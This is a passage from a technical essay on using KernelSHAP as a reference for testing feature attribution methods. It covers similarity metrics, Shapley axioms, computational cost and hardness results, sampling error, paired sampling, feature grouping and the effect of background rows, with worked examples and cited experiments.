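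Doubling every value gives the worst distance in the table but perfect scores on all the measures of pattern and order. In a test of an estimator, doubling would be a serious error because the attributions sum to 6 instead of 3, so distance and R² are better scores for that purpose. Pearson correlation can compare methods whose numbers have different units, such as Shapley values and L2X's weights, which suits a benchmark like XAI-Bench, but it can't detect errors in scale or a constant added to every feature.

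Cosine similarity can also be fairly high when the attribution values are inaccurate. The version of ShapPFN without the SHAP loss had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with KernelSHAP, but an R² of only 0.179.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compared KernelSHAP with an exact algorithm for Shapley values using top-k overlap, the number of top-ranked features that two attributions share. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per explanation, compared with 19.8 seconds for the exact algorithm. For 58% of the predictions, their top-four sets shared at most two features. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, was 0.44.

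The paper attributes the mismatch to KernelSHAP's approximation. Top-k overlap can exaggerate such errors because a tiny change can swap the fourth and fifth features when their values are nearly equal. It can also miss large errors that don't change the top four.

### The case for using KernelSHAP

Attribution methods often disagree, and without a reference standard, a tester can report that two methods differ but not which one to prefer. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

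KernelSHAP only needs the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so a benchmark can use it as the reference for linear models, decision trees and neural networks. A reference method that relied on gradients or tree structure would restrict which models the benchmark could include.

For a fixed value function, KernelSHAP also converges to a unique answer. A tester who doubts a run can repeat it with different random coalitions, or double the number of coalitions, and see how much the attributions change. More computation reduces the error in KernelSHAP's estimates, but it can't do the same for human judgements of importance.

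Another argument is that simpler tests can miss contributions that Shapley values detect. Liu and colleagues point out that several popular metrics judge each feature by removing it from a single set of other features, which can be unreliable for highly nonlinear models. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two warning signs is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing one leaves the output at 1, so a one-at-a-time test gives both signs zero importance. The Shapley calculation averages over all coalitions, including those where the other sign is absent, and gives each sign 0.5.

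Finally, several software packages provide versions of KernelSHAP, so other researchers can rerun a comparison without writing a new estimator if they know the original settings.

These are good reasons to test estimators against a converged KernelSHAP run, and they also make it a convenient common reference for other methods. But convenience and convergence don't establish that the values KernelSHAP converges to are faithful, so advocates of the practice need some further reason to treat those values as correct.

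### What the 2017 user study can support

Lundberg and Lee offered human judgement as one reason. They assumed that good explanations should be consistent with explanations from people who understand the model. In their user study, participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, divided a sickness score or prize money.

In the sickness game, the first symptom to arrive raises the score from 0 to 5 and the second lowers it to 2, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1. Splitting the score of 2 equally between the two interchangeable symptoms gives the same result. People's agreement with it is therefore weak evidence that they accept the averaging over orders that distinguishes the Shapley value from other symmetric rules.

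In the prize-money game, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won a joint prize of $5, set by the best individual score. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men share equally the $4 that either could have earned alone, and the first man gets the extra dollar. Removing one man at a time would give $1, $0 and $0, because only the first man's absence would lower the prize, from $5 to $4.

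Participants' answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with competing methods. But the task asked them to divide a total, which builds efficiency into the question, and a story about prize money encourages people to think about fairness. Lundberg and Lee also reported only the most common answer in each group, so readers can't tell how much the participants disagreed.

The sickness score also shows why an attribution that matches how people divide credit may not be a good guide to the model. With both symptoms present, each has an attribution of +1, which suggests that the cough raised the score. Yet if the cough went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5. Someone who relied on the attribution to predict the effect of treating the cough would get the direction wrong.

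### The argument in four premises

The argument for treating agreement with KernelSHAP as evidence of faithfulness needs four premises:

1. A good attribution must have the Shapley properties.
2. The chosen value function represents the model's behaviour.
3. A finite KernelSHAP run is close to the exact Shapley values for that value function.
4. Closeness to those Shapley values is faithfulness.

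If all four premises are true, an attribution that closely matches the run is faithful, and one that differs greatly from it is not. Testing an estimator requires only premise 3, provided the estimator and the reference use the same value function.

Lundberg and Lee argue that any additive attribution method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both. They see this as a strong reason to use SHAP values in all such methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who already wants those properties. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct, because this amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers.

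In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, then assume that features are independent so that KernelSHAP can use the marginal one. When features are dependent, the two functions generally give different Shapley values.

An image experiment by Jethani and colleagues suggests how much the method of filling in absent features can matter. They divided each image into 196 patches, too many to compute ground-truth Shapley values, so they removed patches in order of attributed importance and plotted how often a separate evaluation network still predicted the original class. A smaller area under this curve is better. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP scored 0.64 when it filled absent patches with zeros and 0.54 when it used the surrogate. But they trained the evaluation network in much the same way as the surrogate, which may have favoured the surrogate's explanations.

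Published KernelSHAP runs vary greatly in size. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses only 64 samples and 32 background rows in a comparison of running times. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measures KernelSHAP's error on text classifiers with 5,000 features, whose Shapley values its own method can compute almost exactly. With 1,000 samples and the same 30 background texts as that method, KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically 10–43% of that text's largest attribution, depending on the dataset. If such a run is used as the reference, a less accurate estimator could easily rank above a more accurate one.

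**Closeness and faithfulness.** Lundberg and Lee ran a small test of this premise without relying on human opinion. They used attributions to choose 20% of the pixels to mask in images of the digit 8, aiming to make a neural network read each one as a 3. They interpreted the change in the network's log odds over 20 images as support for using better estimates of SHAP values.

More recent tests give less support. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, and SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations on collections of similarly accurate models. On California housing data, LIME's average faithfulness score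 was 0.71 and SHAP's was 0.63. Either result could reflect a problem with the value function or the SHAP estimates, but both show that a method can match Shapley values without doing best on a direct test of behaviour.

The choice of test can also determine which method scores best. Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness correlation, which removes random groups of features and correlates each drop in output with the sum of the group's attributions. If each group contains one feature, attributions computed by removing one feature at a time always score 1, because they are the drops in output. In the three-feature example, the exact Shapley values score slightly lower.

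Stiller and colleagues use a different score for faithfulness, a weighted R² that measures how well the attributions predict v(S) on random coalitions. Its weights are the Shapley kernel, so maximising it is the same as minimising KernelSHAP's regression error. On the full set of coalitions, the exact Shapley values therefore score highest among attributions with the correct total. In the three-feature example that score is 0.95 rather than 1 because features 2 and 3 interact. The score is useful for comparing estimators without a reference, but it can't provide independent evidence that Shapley values are faithful.

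## Cost and sampling error as the number of features grows

A KernelSHAP run can replace the exact Shapley values only if its estimates are close to them, and accurate estimates become harder to get as the number of features, d, increases. With ten features, KernelSHAP can evaluate every coalition, so there is no sampling error, but with several hundred it can evaluate only a tiny fraction of them. Its accuracy then depends on how many coalitions it evaluates, m, and how it chooses them.

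### The exact cost and the sampled cost

Lundberg and Lee give the computational complexity of the exact regression as order 2^d + d³. The first term is the number of coalitions, each of which needs a value of v, and the second is the arithmetic for solving the equations. With 30 features, the arithmetic takes about 27,000 steps, but there are more than a billion coalitions. If each value of v took a millisecond, explaining one prediction would take about 12 days.

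A method that only queries the model must evaluate every coalition to compute exact Shapley values. Each one has a non-zero weight in the Shapley formula, so the value of a single unexamined coalition could change the answer.

Sampling reduces the number of evaluations from 2^d to m. Setting up the equations then takes roughly m·d² steps, and solving them takes roughly d³. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that the evaluations typically take more time than the arithmetic. The table shows the number of evaluations and arithmetic steps for the SHAP library's default budget.

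| Features | All coalitions (2^d) | Default budget (2d + 2,048) | Arithmetic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,068, enough for all of them | 0.1 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2,108 | 1.9 million |
| 784 (28×28 image, by pixel) | about 10^236 | 3,616 | 2.7 billion |
| 50,176 (224×224 image, by pixel) | about 10^15,104 | 102,400 | 380 trillion |

Each evaluation also requires a model output for every background row. For the largest image, the regression matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A well-equipped laboratory could do such a run, but the run would cover almost none of the coalitions.

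### Which models allow an exact calculation

Someone who knows a model's internal structure can sometimes compute Shapley values exactly without the 2^d evaluations. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value under the marginal value function is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average in the background set. Computer scientists have studied which other models have such shortcuts.

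A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, which is generally considered harder still.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One half of the proof follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average. The other half recovers the Shapley values from the model's average output under a series of altered feature distributions.

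The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that sum the outputs of many trees. But it is #P-hard for logistic regression, even when all inputs are equally likely. Neural networks with sigmoid activations are at least as hard, because each of their neurons is a logistic regression.

This result doesn't establish whether Shapley values are hard to compute for KernelSHAP, which averages the model's output over a finite background set. Running the model on each row gives that average, so computing it can't be what makes the Shapley values hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove a hardness result for finite datasets, but it applies to the conditional value function, whereas KernelSHAP normally uses the marginal one.

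*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the marginal value function and a finite background set, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add their trees' outputs. Even with a single background row, exact values are intractable for ensembles whose trees vote on a class, for sigmoid networks and for recurrent networks with ReLU activations.

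Marzouk and colleagues' proof for voting trees encodes a logical puzzle as a model. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all m of its clauses. They build one tree for each clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature is switched on, and add m − 1 trees that always vote 0. The ensemble reaches a majority only if all m clause trees vote 1. The extra feature therefore has a positive Shapley value exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast algorithm for the Shapley value would also solve the puzzle quickly. This difficulty would not arise if the ensemble added the trees' outputs instead of taking a majority vote, because Shapley values could then be computed for each tree separately and summed.

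Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, locate the boundary more precisely for models with binary features and a binary output. Again assuming independent features, they give a polynomial-time algorithm for logical circuits in which the branches of each AND use different features (decomposability) and the branches of each OR are never true together (determinism). Binary decision trees can be written as such circuits. If either property is missing, the problem is #P-hard.

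Arenas and colleagues also show that Shapley values can be hard to approximate. They consider models that output yes if at least one of several conditions holds, where each condition requires at most two features to be present. Under standard assumptions, no efficient randomised algorithm can guarantee estimates within any chosen percentage of the true Shapley values for all such models. If conditions can require any number of features, no efficient algorithm can even reliably determine which of two features has the larger value.

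The width of a neural network (the number of neurons in each layer) seems to affect the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values more than its depth (the number of layers). Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, study binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. Exact Shapley values for these networks can be computed in polynomial time when the width is bounded, but computing them remains hard when only the depth is bounded.

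These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular network is hard to explain. They also don't rule out small absolute errors, but a sampled estimate within 0.01 of a Shapley value of 0.0001 can still be wrong by a factor of 100. A tester can use exact values as the reference for linear models and sums of trees, but will usually have to use an estimate for a network with hundreds of features.

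### Too few coalitions to determine the answer

The efficiency condition fixes the sum of the d attributions, so the regression has d − 1 free values to determine. Each coalition gives one equation, for the sum of its members' attributions. A run therefore needs at least d − 1 independent equations, none of which can be derived from the others and the efficiency condition.

Suppose a run on the three-feature example draws only {2} and {1, 3}, whose values are 0 and 2.5. Fitting the first value exactly requires φ2 = 0. Fitting the second requires φ1 + φ3 = 2.5, which leaves 0.5 for φ2 because the total must be 3. Least squares gives φ2 = 0.25, which leaves 2.75 for features 1 and 3. The run doesn't determine how to divide the 2.75 between them, so the exact values (2, 0.25, 0.75) fit no better than (0.75, 0.25, 2).

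The software needs a rule for choosing among these answers. Musco and Witter choose the one closest to an equal division of the total, which here is (1.375, 0.25, 1.375). A lasso penalty doesn't single out one answer, because it is the same for every split of 2.75 into two non-negative parts, so the result would depend on how the solver breaks ties.

With hundreds of features, a lasso usually favours answers in which most features get zero. If the model uses all its features, this preference would produce a sparse answer for which the sampled coalitions provide no evidence.

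The example also shows that a coalition and its complement supply only one independent equation. The SHAP library uses coalitions in such pairs, so its default budget of 2d + 2,048 yields at most d + 1,024 independent equations for d − 1 amounts. That is 1,054 equations for 29 amounts with 30 features, 1,808 for 783 with 784 features, and 51,200 for 50,175 with 50,176 features. In the last case, the regression has very few spare equations per amount to average out the effects of interactions.

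Some published runs are in this range or below it. *QuadraSHAP* gave KernelSHAP 1,000 samples for text classifiers with 5,000 features, which left at least 3,999 of the 4,999 free amounts undetermined by the data. The errors it measured therefore reflect the tie-breaking rule or the penalty as well as random sampling. *OperatorSHAP* gave KernelSHAP 2,048 evaluations for 1,024 grid points. If those evaluations came in complementary pairs, they supplied at most 1,024 equations for 1,023 free amounts, which may help explain why the correlation with the reference fell to 0.05.

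### How sampling error falls with the budget

Once a run has plenty of independent equations, the variance of the estimates across repeated runs is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of coalitions sampled. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many coalitions and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. Covert and Lee prove the 1/m rule only for a modified version of KernelSHAP. For the original, they found that the variance multiplied by m stayed roughly constant as the run continued.

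Lundberg and Lee's 2017 MNIST runs used 50,000 samples. By this rule, using today's default of 3,616 instead would make the typical error about 3.7 times as large (√(50,000/3,616)), assuming that both runs draw coalitions the same way and estimate a value for each of the 784 pixels.

The 1/m rule assumes independent draws, so the same coalition can be drawn more than once. Musco and Witter point out that estimates can therefore remain inaccurate even after 2^d draws, although evaluating each coalition once would give the exact answer. The SHAP library mostly avoids this by enumerating coalitions where it can, so with few features its error can drop to zero sooner than the 1/m rule predicts.

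The number of features also affects the error at a given budget. To tell features i and j apart, the regression needs coalitions that contain one but not the other. Under KernelSHAP's sampling scheme, the chance that a coalition contains i but not j is 1/(2H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). This is 18% with 10 features and 7% with 784, so a smaller share of the draws helps with any one comparison. If the additive fit misses v by about the same typical amount σ on all coalitions, the variance of each attribution is approximately

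2H · (1 − 1/d) · σ² / m

This grows slowly with d, but the attributions usually get smaller. Suppose the attributions sum to 1, all d features contribute equally, and σ is 0.1. By the formula, keeping the typical error to 10% of each attribution then requires about 500 coalitions with 10 features, 6,900 with 30 and 8.9 million with 784. The required number grows slightly faster than d², while the SHAP library's default grows in proportion to d. These figures are illustrative, since real models differ in σ and in how evenly they spread their attributions. A model that depends on a few of its 784 inputs would need far fewer coalitions to estimate the large attributions accurately.

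### Why bias matters less

An estimator is biased if its average over many runs differs from the right answer. Averaging more runs of the same size doesn't remove this error. KernelSHAP might be biased because it estimates both a matrix and a vector from the same random coalitions, then multiplies the vector by the matrix's inverse. Covert and Lee could not determine its bias mathematically, but they proved that a modified version is unbiased. This version replaces the estimated matrix with its exact value, which depends only on d.

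They then ran both versions 100 times on each of 100 predictions from three datasets, using 256 samples per run. Bias here means the squared distance between the average estimate and the reference values.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP: bias | KernelSHAP: variance | Unbiased version: bias | Unbiased version: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0000 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0208 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0000 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 |
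| German credit | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 | 0.2561 |

The unbiased version's higher measured bias is measurement noise. The average of 100 runs has a hundredth of the variance of one run, which matches the reported figures. KernelSHAP's bias is too small to show in four decimal places. Its variance is 20 to more than 1,000 times smaller than the unbiased version's, so Covert and Lee recommend the original KernelSHAP.

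An additive game, where v has no interactions, shows why the original KernelSHAP does so well. Every equation in the regression holds exactly, so KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values as soon as it has d − 1 independent equations. The random errors in its matrix and vector cancel. In the unbiased version, only the vector contains random errors, so they do not cancel, and the estimates vary from run to run even in this case.

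The finding applies to KernelSHAP without a penalty and with enough coalitions to determine the fit. A lasso penalty pulls attributions towards zero in every run, and this bias can be large.

### When to stop

Covert and Lee propose a stopping rule for choosing the budget. The run stops when the largest standard deviation among the attributions is less than a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. They suggest t = 0.01 as an example.

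The standard deviations of the original KernelSHAP's attributions can be estimated by dividing a run into blocks, computing separate attributions from each block and measuring how much these vary. Variance is roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of coalitions evaluated, so the standard deviation for the whole run is the standard deviation across blocks divided by the square root of the number of blocks. Suppose a run has evaluated 2,000 coalitions in ten blocks of 200, and the attribution that varies most has a standard deviation of 0.063 across the blocks. Its standard deviation for the whole run is about 0.063/√10 = 0.02.

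If the largest attribution is 0.4 and the smallest is −0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The target is 0.01, so the standard deviation must fall to a quarter of its current value. The forecast is

2,000 × (0.04/0.01)² = 32,000 coalitions

A tester can forecast early in a run how many samples it will need, then decide whether completing it is practical. Covert and Lee compared such forecasts with the number of samples actually needed. The forecasts were too high on average but became more accurate as the runs continued.

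The method is harder to use with many features. Each block must contain enough coalitions to determine the regression, so blocks of 200 would be too small for 784 features. Blocks of 5,000 would be reasonable, but ten of them would use 50,000 coalitions before the tester had a usable estimate of the error.

Stopping at t = 0.01 also does little to ensure that small attributions are accurate. Suppose one feature has a Shapley value of 1 and 200 others have 0.005 each. The gap is about 1, so the rule allows a standard deviation of 0.01, twice the value of each small attribution. Those 200 features account for half the total, but their signs and order in the accepted run could be mostly noise. An agreement score that uses the full ranking would then penalise a method whose values were all correct. Reporting the standard deviations with the reference would let readers see which comparisons are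 reliable.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee's other improvement is pairing, which means evaluating the complement of every coalition they draw. They measured how many samples each of four estimators needed to reach the same average squared error, using 100 predictions from each of four datasets. The table shows those numbers relative to KernelSHAP with pairing.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast-cancer genes |
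|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP without pairing | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Unbiased version with pairing | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Unbiased version without pairing | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |

Pairing therefore reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of about nine on average. The reduction in model evaluations may be smaller, because the paper doesn't state whether this comparison counts a pair as one sample or two. Its pseudocode counts a pair as one. If the comparison does too, the reduction factors for model evaluations are half as large, at roughly 6.4, 3.7, 6.9 and 1.2.

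The three-feature example shows why pairing helps. In its regression, each single feature and its complement gave two targets for that feature, and the exact Shapley value was their midpoint. Two such pairs determine all three values, since the third is the total minus the other two.

This works whenever features interact only in pairs. If a coalition contains only one feature of an interacting pair, its value leaves out their joint effect, while the complement's equation assigns all of that effect to the feature in the coalition. Averaging the two gives that feature half, which is its Shapley share. The errors don't cancel for interactions among three features. In the earlier game, for example, each midpoint was 1/2 but each Shapley value was 1/3.

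Covert and Lee's proof that paired sampling lowers variance covers only the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and only games that meet a certain mathematical condition. For the original KernelSHAP, the evidence is experimental. The SHAP library uses paired sampling by default, so its users already get most of the reduction in variance.

The smallest saving was on the breast-cancer data, which originally had 17,814 genes for 510 patients. Covert and Lee tried ten random selections of 100 genes and used the one that gave the best model. They limited the number of genes to prevent overfitting, not to reduce the computation needed to explain the model. With only 100 genes, the comparison doesn't show how well pairing works with thousands of features. To explain a model that used all the genes, KernelSHAP would need at least 17,813 independent equations, and therefore at least 17,813 pairs, to determine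 the attributions without a penalty.

### Using a long run as the truth

Covert and Lee measured KernelSHAP's error by comparing estimates from short runs with those from longer runs, which they sampled until convergence and treated as the true Shapley values.

Sampling error in the reference has little effect on the measured error of a much shorter run. If the reference uses M independent draws and the tested run uses m, the expected squared distance between them is proportional to 1/m + 1/M. A reference 100 times as long as the tested run inflates the measured squared error by only 1%, while one of the same length doubles it.

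Covert and Lee calculated the savings from pairing using the variation between repeated runs, not the long runs. But they assumed that bias is negligible, which they had checked against the long runs. The proof that both versions of KernelSHAP converge to the exact Shapley values supports that check. With a dozen features, a tester can also avoid the circularity by evaluating every coalition.

Checking for convergence can only reveal errors that differ between runs. If every run uses the same unrepresentative background set, they will all converge to the same unsuitable values. Limiting the explanation to ten features can likewise select the same ten each time and set the rest to zero. A run with far too few coalitions may also look stable if its tie-breaking rule always divides the attribution almost equally among features. Two runs with the same random seed will agree perfectly because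 they use the same coalitions.

A low standard deviation is good evidence that a run's estimates are close to the values they would converge to under the same settings. If those settings include a penalty or a feature limit, those values may differ from the exact Shapley values, even for the chosen v and background set.

### Grouping features

One way to avoid a huge budget is to use fewer players. Lundberg and Lee's framework lets each player stand for part of the input, such as a word in a text or a superpixel (a patch of neighbouring pixels). Dividing a 224-by-224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels leaves 196 players instead of 50,176. The default budget of 2,440 then gives up to 1,220 independent equations for 195 amounts, and the number of arithmetic steps falls from 380 trillion to about 100 million.

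Even with features grouped into patches, there are about 10^59 coalitions, so the attributions are still estimates. Grouping also hides detail. If a sentence is treated as a single player, and one word in it raises the score by 0.4 while another lowers it by 0.4, the sentence may get an attribution of zero.

Grouping can also change how much credit each part of the input receives. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when all ten pixels of a short stroke are present. Nine lie in one patch and one lies in the next. If the pixels are the players, each gets 0.1, so the patches' totals are 0.9 and 0.1. If the patches are the players, each gets 0.5, because neither has any effect without the other. Moving the boundary by one pixel could put the whole stroke in one patch, which would then get 1.

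A group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model's features interact only in pairs. When two interacting features belong to different groups, each group gets half of their joint effect, just as each feature would. But image classifiers and language models typically combine many inputs at once, so a group's value can differ from that sum.

Both answers are exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies to a given way of simplifying the input, so it doesn't determine which grouping to use. A tester who scores a pixel-level method against patch-level KernelSHAP has to add up the method's pixel values within each patch. In the stroke example, the exact pixel values add up to patch totals of 0.9 and 0.1, but the patch-level reference is 0.5 and 0.5. The test would count a method that returned the exact pixel values as wrong, and using more samples wouldn't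 change that.

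## How the background set changes the cost and the answer

KernelSHAP computes each value v(S) by averaging the model's output over the background rows, so a larger background set requires more model evaluations for every coalition. The rows also help define the game, so two runs with different rows can disagree even when neither has any error from sampling coalitions.

### The full cost of a run

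The number of model outputs that a run needs is approximately

inputs explained × coalitions per input × background rows

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes using about 100 random training rows to limit this cost for large models.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 predictions on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, one run needed about 922 million model outputs (9,000 × 1,024 × 100) and took roughly 24 hours on one L40S, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The table shows how the cost would change with other background sizes at the same speed.

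| Background rows | Model outputs | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 million | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 922 million | 1 day |
| 1,600 | 14.7 billion | 16 days |
| 36,000 (all the training data) | 332 billion | 360 days |

The time per output depends on the model. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) used 128 background rows to explain about 9,000 predictions of a neural network in half an hour on a personal computer. Using the full background took about 60 times as long.

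Running time is proportional to the number of background rows, so a tester can predict it from a short pilot run. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) suggests timing a run with 100 rows and scaling up the result to find the largest background the tester has time to run.

### Each background row defines its own game

The three-feature example explains the model 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1,1,1), with (0,0,0) and (0,1,0) as its background rows. Each row can also serve as a complete background set:

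| Background set | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1,0) only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both rows | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the first row, features 2 and 3 both start at 0, so they share the credit for their product equally. With the second row, feature 2 is already 1, so feature 3 gets all the credit.

When the background set contains both rows, each feature's Shapley value is the average of its values for the two rows used separately. This is true for any model, because v(S) is an average over background rows and the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. All three lines of the table are exact Shapley values for the same model and input, and only the background set changes between them, so the background set is part of the estimand.

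*The Explanation Game* (2019) bases a procedure on this fact. The analyst chooses a question and a matching distribution of reference rows, estimates the Shapley values separately for each row in a sample, and then summarises them. The paper argues that the reference distribution should be an explicit input to the method, not "an implementation detail". Keeping the single-row values also shows how much they vary between rows. In the example, feature 2's attribution of 0.25 is not the right value for either row.

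### Sampling error versus a different question

Suppose the two rows in the example represent two kinds of customer in a large population, and a share p of customers are the second kind. The exact Shapley values are then 2 for feature 1, 0.5·(1 − p) for feature 2 and 0.5·(1 + p) for feature 3.

If p is 0.5, the exact value for feature 2 is 0.25. A random sample of 100 customers usually won't contain exactly 50 of each kind, so the estimate will typically have a sampling error of about 0.025. With 10,000 customers, the typical error falls to 0.0025.

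If the tester instead uses a population where p is 0.9, the exact value for feature 2 is 0.05. Sampling more customers from the first population would not give this value, because the tester would still be comparing the input with a different group of people.

Geada and colleagues explain the output of a model that adds up four features. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the output is 10. With a single background row of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

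For a model that adds its features, each exact attribution is the feature's value minus its background average. The uniform distribution averages 5, so the exact attributions are −4, −3, −2 and −1. Using only 100 rows accounts for errors of 0.07 to 0.34. The rest of the change, exactly 5 for each feature, comes from switching from the row of zeros to the uniform background. This switch also reverses the order of importance, since feature 4 has the largest attribution with the row of zeros and the smallest in absolute size with the uniform background.

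Geada and colleagues find the second set of attributions less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works, but they acknowledge that they could choose zeros only because they knew the model's formula. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that single-row backgrounds take little compute, since each coalition needs only one model output, but that tabular data rarely has a neutral row, and choosing zeros, means or medians can change the attributions fundamentally.

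A tester can also choose an unusual background deliberately. Geada and colleagues explained a random forest's predictions of Californian house prices using a background of artificial rows for which the model predicts the lowest price in the training data. Almost all the attributions were positive, because nearly every feature of an ordinary block of houses makes it more expensive than the cheapest blocks. With random training rows as the background, many would be negative. Neither explanation is wrong, but scoring one against the other would measure the effect of changing the background.

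*RelShap* argues that using the training data instead of the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions. However, a heavily skewed or manipulated background can badly distort the explanation.

### How quickly row-sampling error shrinks

If a feature's single-row attributions have standard deviation s, their average over n random background rows has a standard error of s/√n. As with coalitions, halving the error takes four times as much computation.

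Whether 100 rows are enough depends on how the tester will use the attributions. Suppose the attributions of the top two features differ by 0.005 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across rows. With 100 rows, its standard error is 0.01, twice the gap, so the sample often ranks the features in the wrong order. With 1,600 rows, the standard error is 0.0025, half the gap. An error of 0.01 would be harmless if the tester only wanted to know whether an attribution was closer to 0.3 or 0.1.

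A tester can estimate s from a single run. The run computes the model's output for every row and coalition, but normally discards the separate outputs after averaging them. If the tester keeps them, they can fit the regression once for each row without calling the model again.

Yuan and colleagues measured this error on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die, then drew 100 background sets of each size from 100 to 1,000 rows. They used DeepExplainer, which explains neural networks without sampling coalitions, so the variation came from the choice of background rows.

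| Patient measurement | Variance with 100 rows | With 500 rows | With 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 153.31 | 22.16 | 11.21 |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 8.85 | 5.20 |
| Platelet count | 325.33 | 49.46 | 23.21 |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 6.54 | 2.65 |

These figures are sums over the explained patients. Under the s/√n rule, ten times as many rows should cut the variance by a factor of 10. The variance fell by a factor of about 13 over all the measurements together, and by factors of 5 to 23 for individual measurements.

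Even with 1,000 rows, the overall ranking of the measurements still varied. It was more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. The study covers one dataset and one network, so it supports the general rule better than any particular number of rows.

With many features, the tester also has to divide the computing time between rows and coalitions. With m coalitions and n rows, the variance from coalitions is roughly proportional to 1/m and the variance from rows to 1/n. For a fixed product m × n, their sum is smallest when the two variances are equal. If coalitions contribute 4 units of variance and rows contribute 1, using twice as many coalitions and half as many rows makes each contribute 2, which lowers the total from 5 to 4 without changing m × n.

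### Repeating a run with different rows

Hwang and colleagues tested how much explanations change when only the background rows are supposed to change. They used four tabular datasets: Give Me Some Credit, German Credit, Diabetes (medical measurements) and ACS Income (US census records). On each, they trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (an ensemble of trees), an ordinary neural network and an FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data).

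They then explained every prediction in a test set five times, each time using a background set of 100 rows chosen with a different random seed. For each prediction, they compared all ten pairs of runs by the ℓ2 distance between the attributions, the overlap between the top three features, and rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top.

The table shows their results for the FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP. Baniecki and colleagues' method, *compress then explain* (CTE), produces the compressed backgrounds by picking rows that represent the training data better than random rows do.

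| Dataset | Features | Predictions | Top feature differs, random rows | Top feature differs, CTE rows | Top three differ, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% of pairs | 32.0% | 49% |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed across the five random-row runs for 67.7% of borrowers. CTE reduced this only to 62.0%, and on the two smaller datasets it did slightly worse than random rows. On ACS Income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs with random rows.

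The explanations appeared stable when measured by ℓ2 distance. Hwang and colleagues compared the distances with a baseline, the typical distance between two random ways of dividing a total of 0.4 among the features. With 100 background rows, the share of distances above this baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

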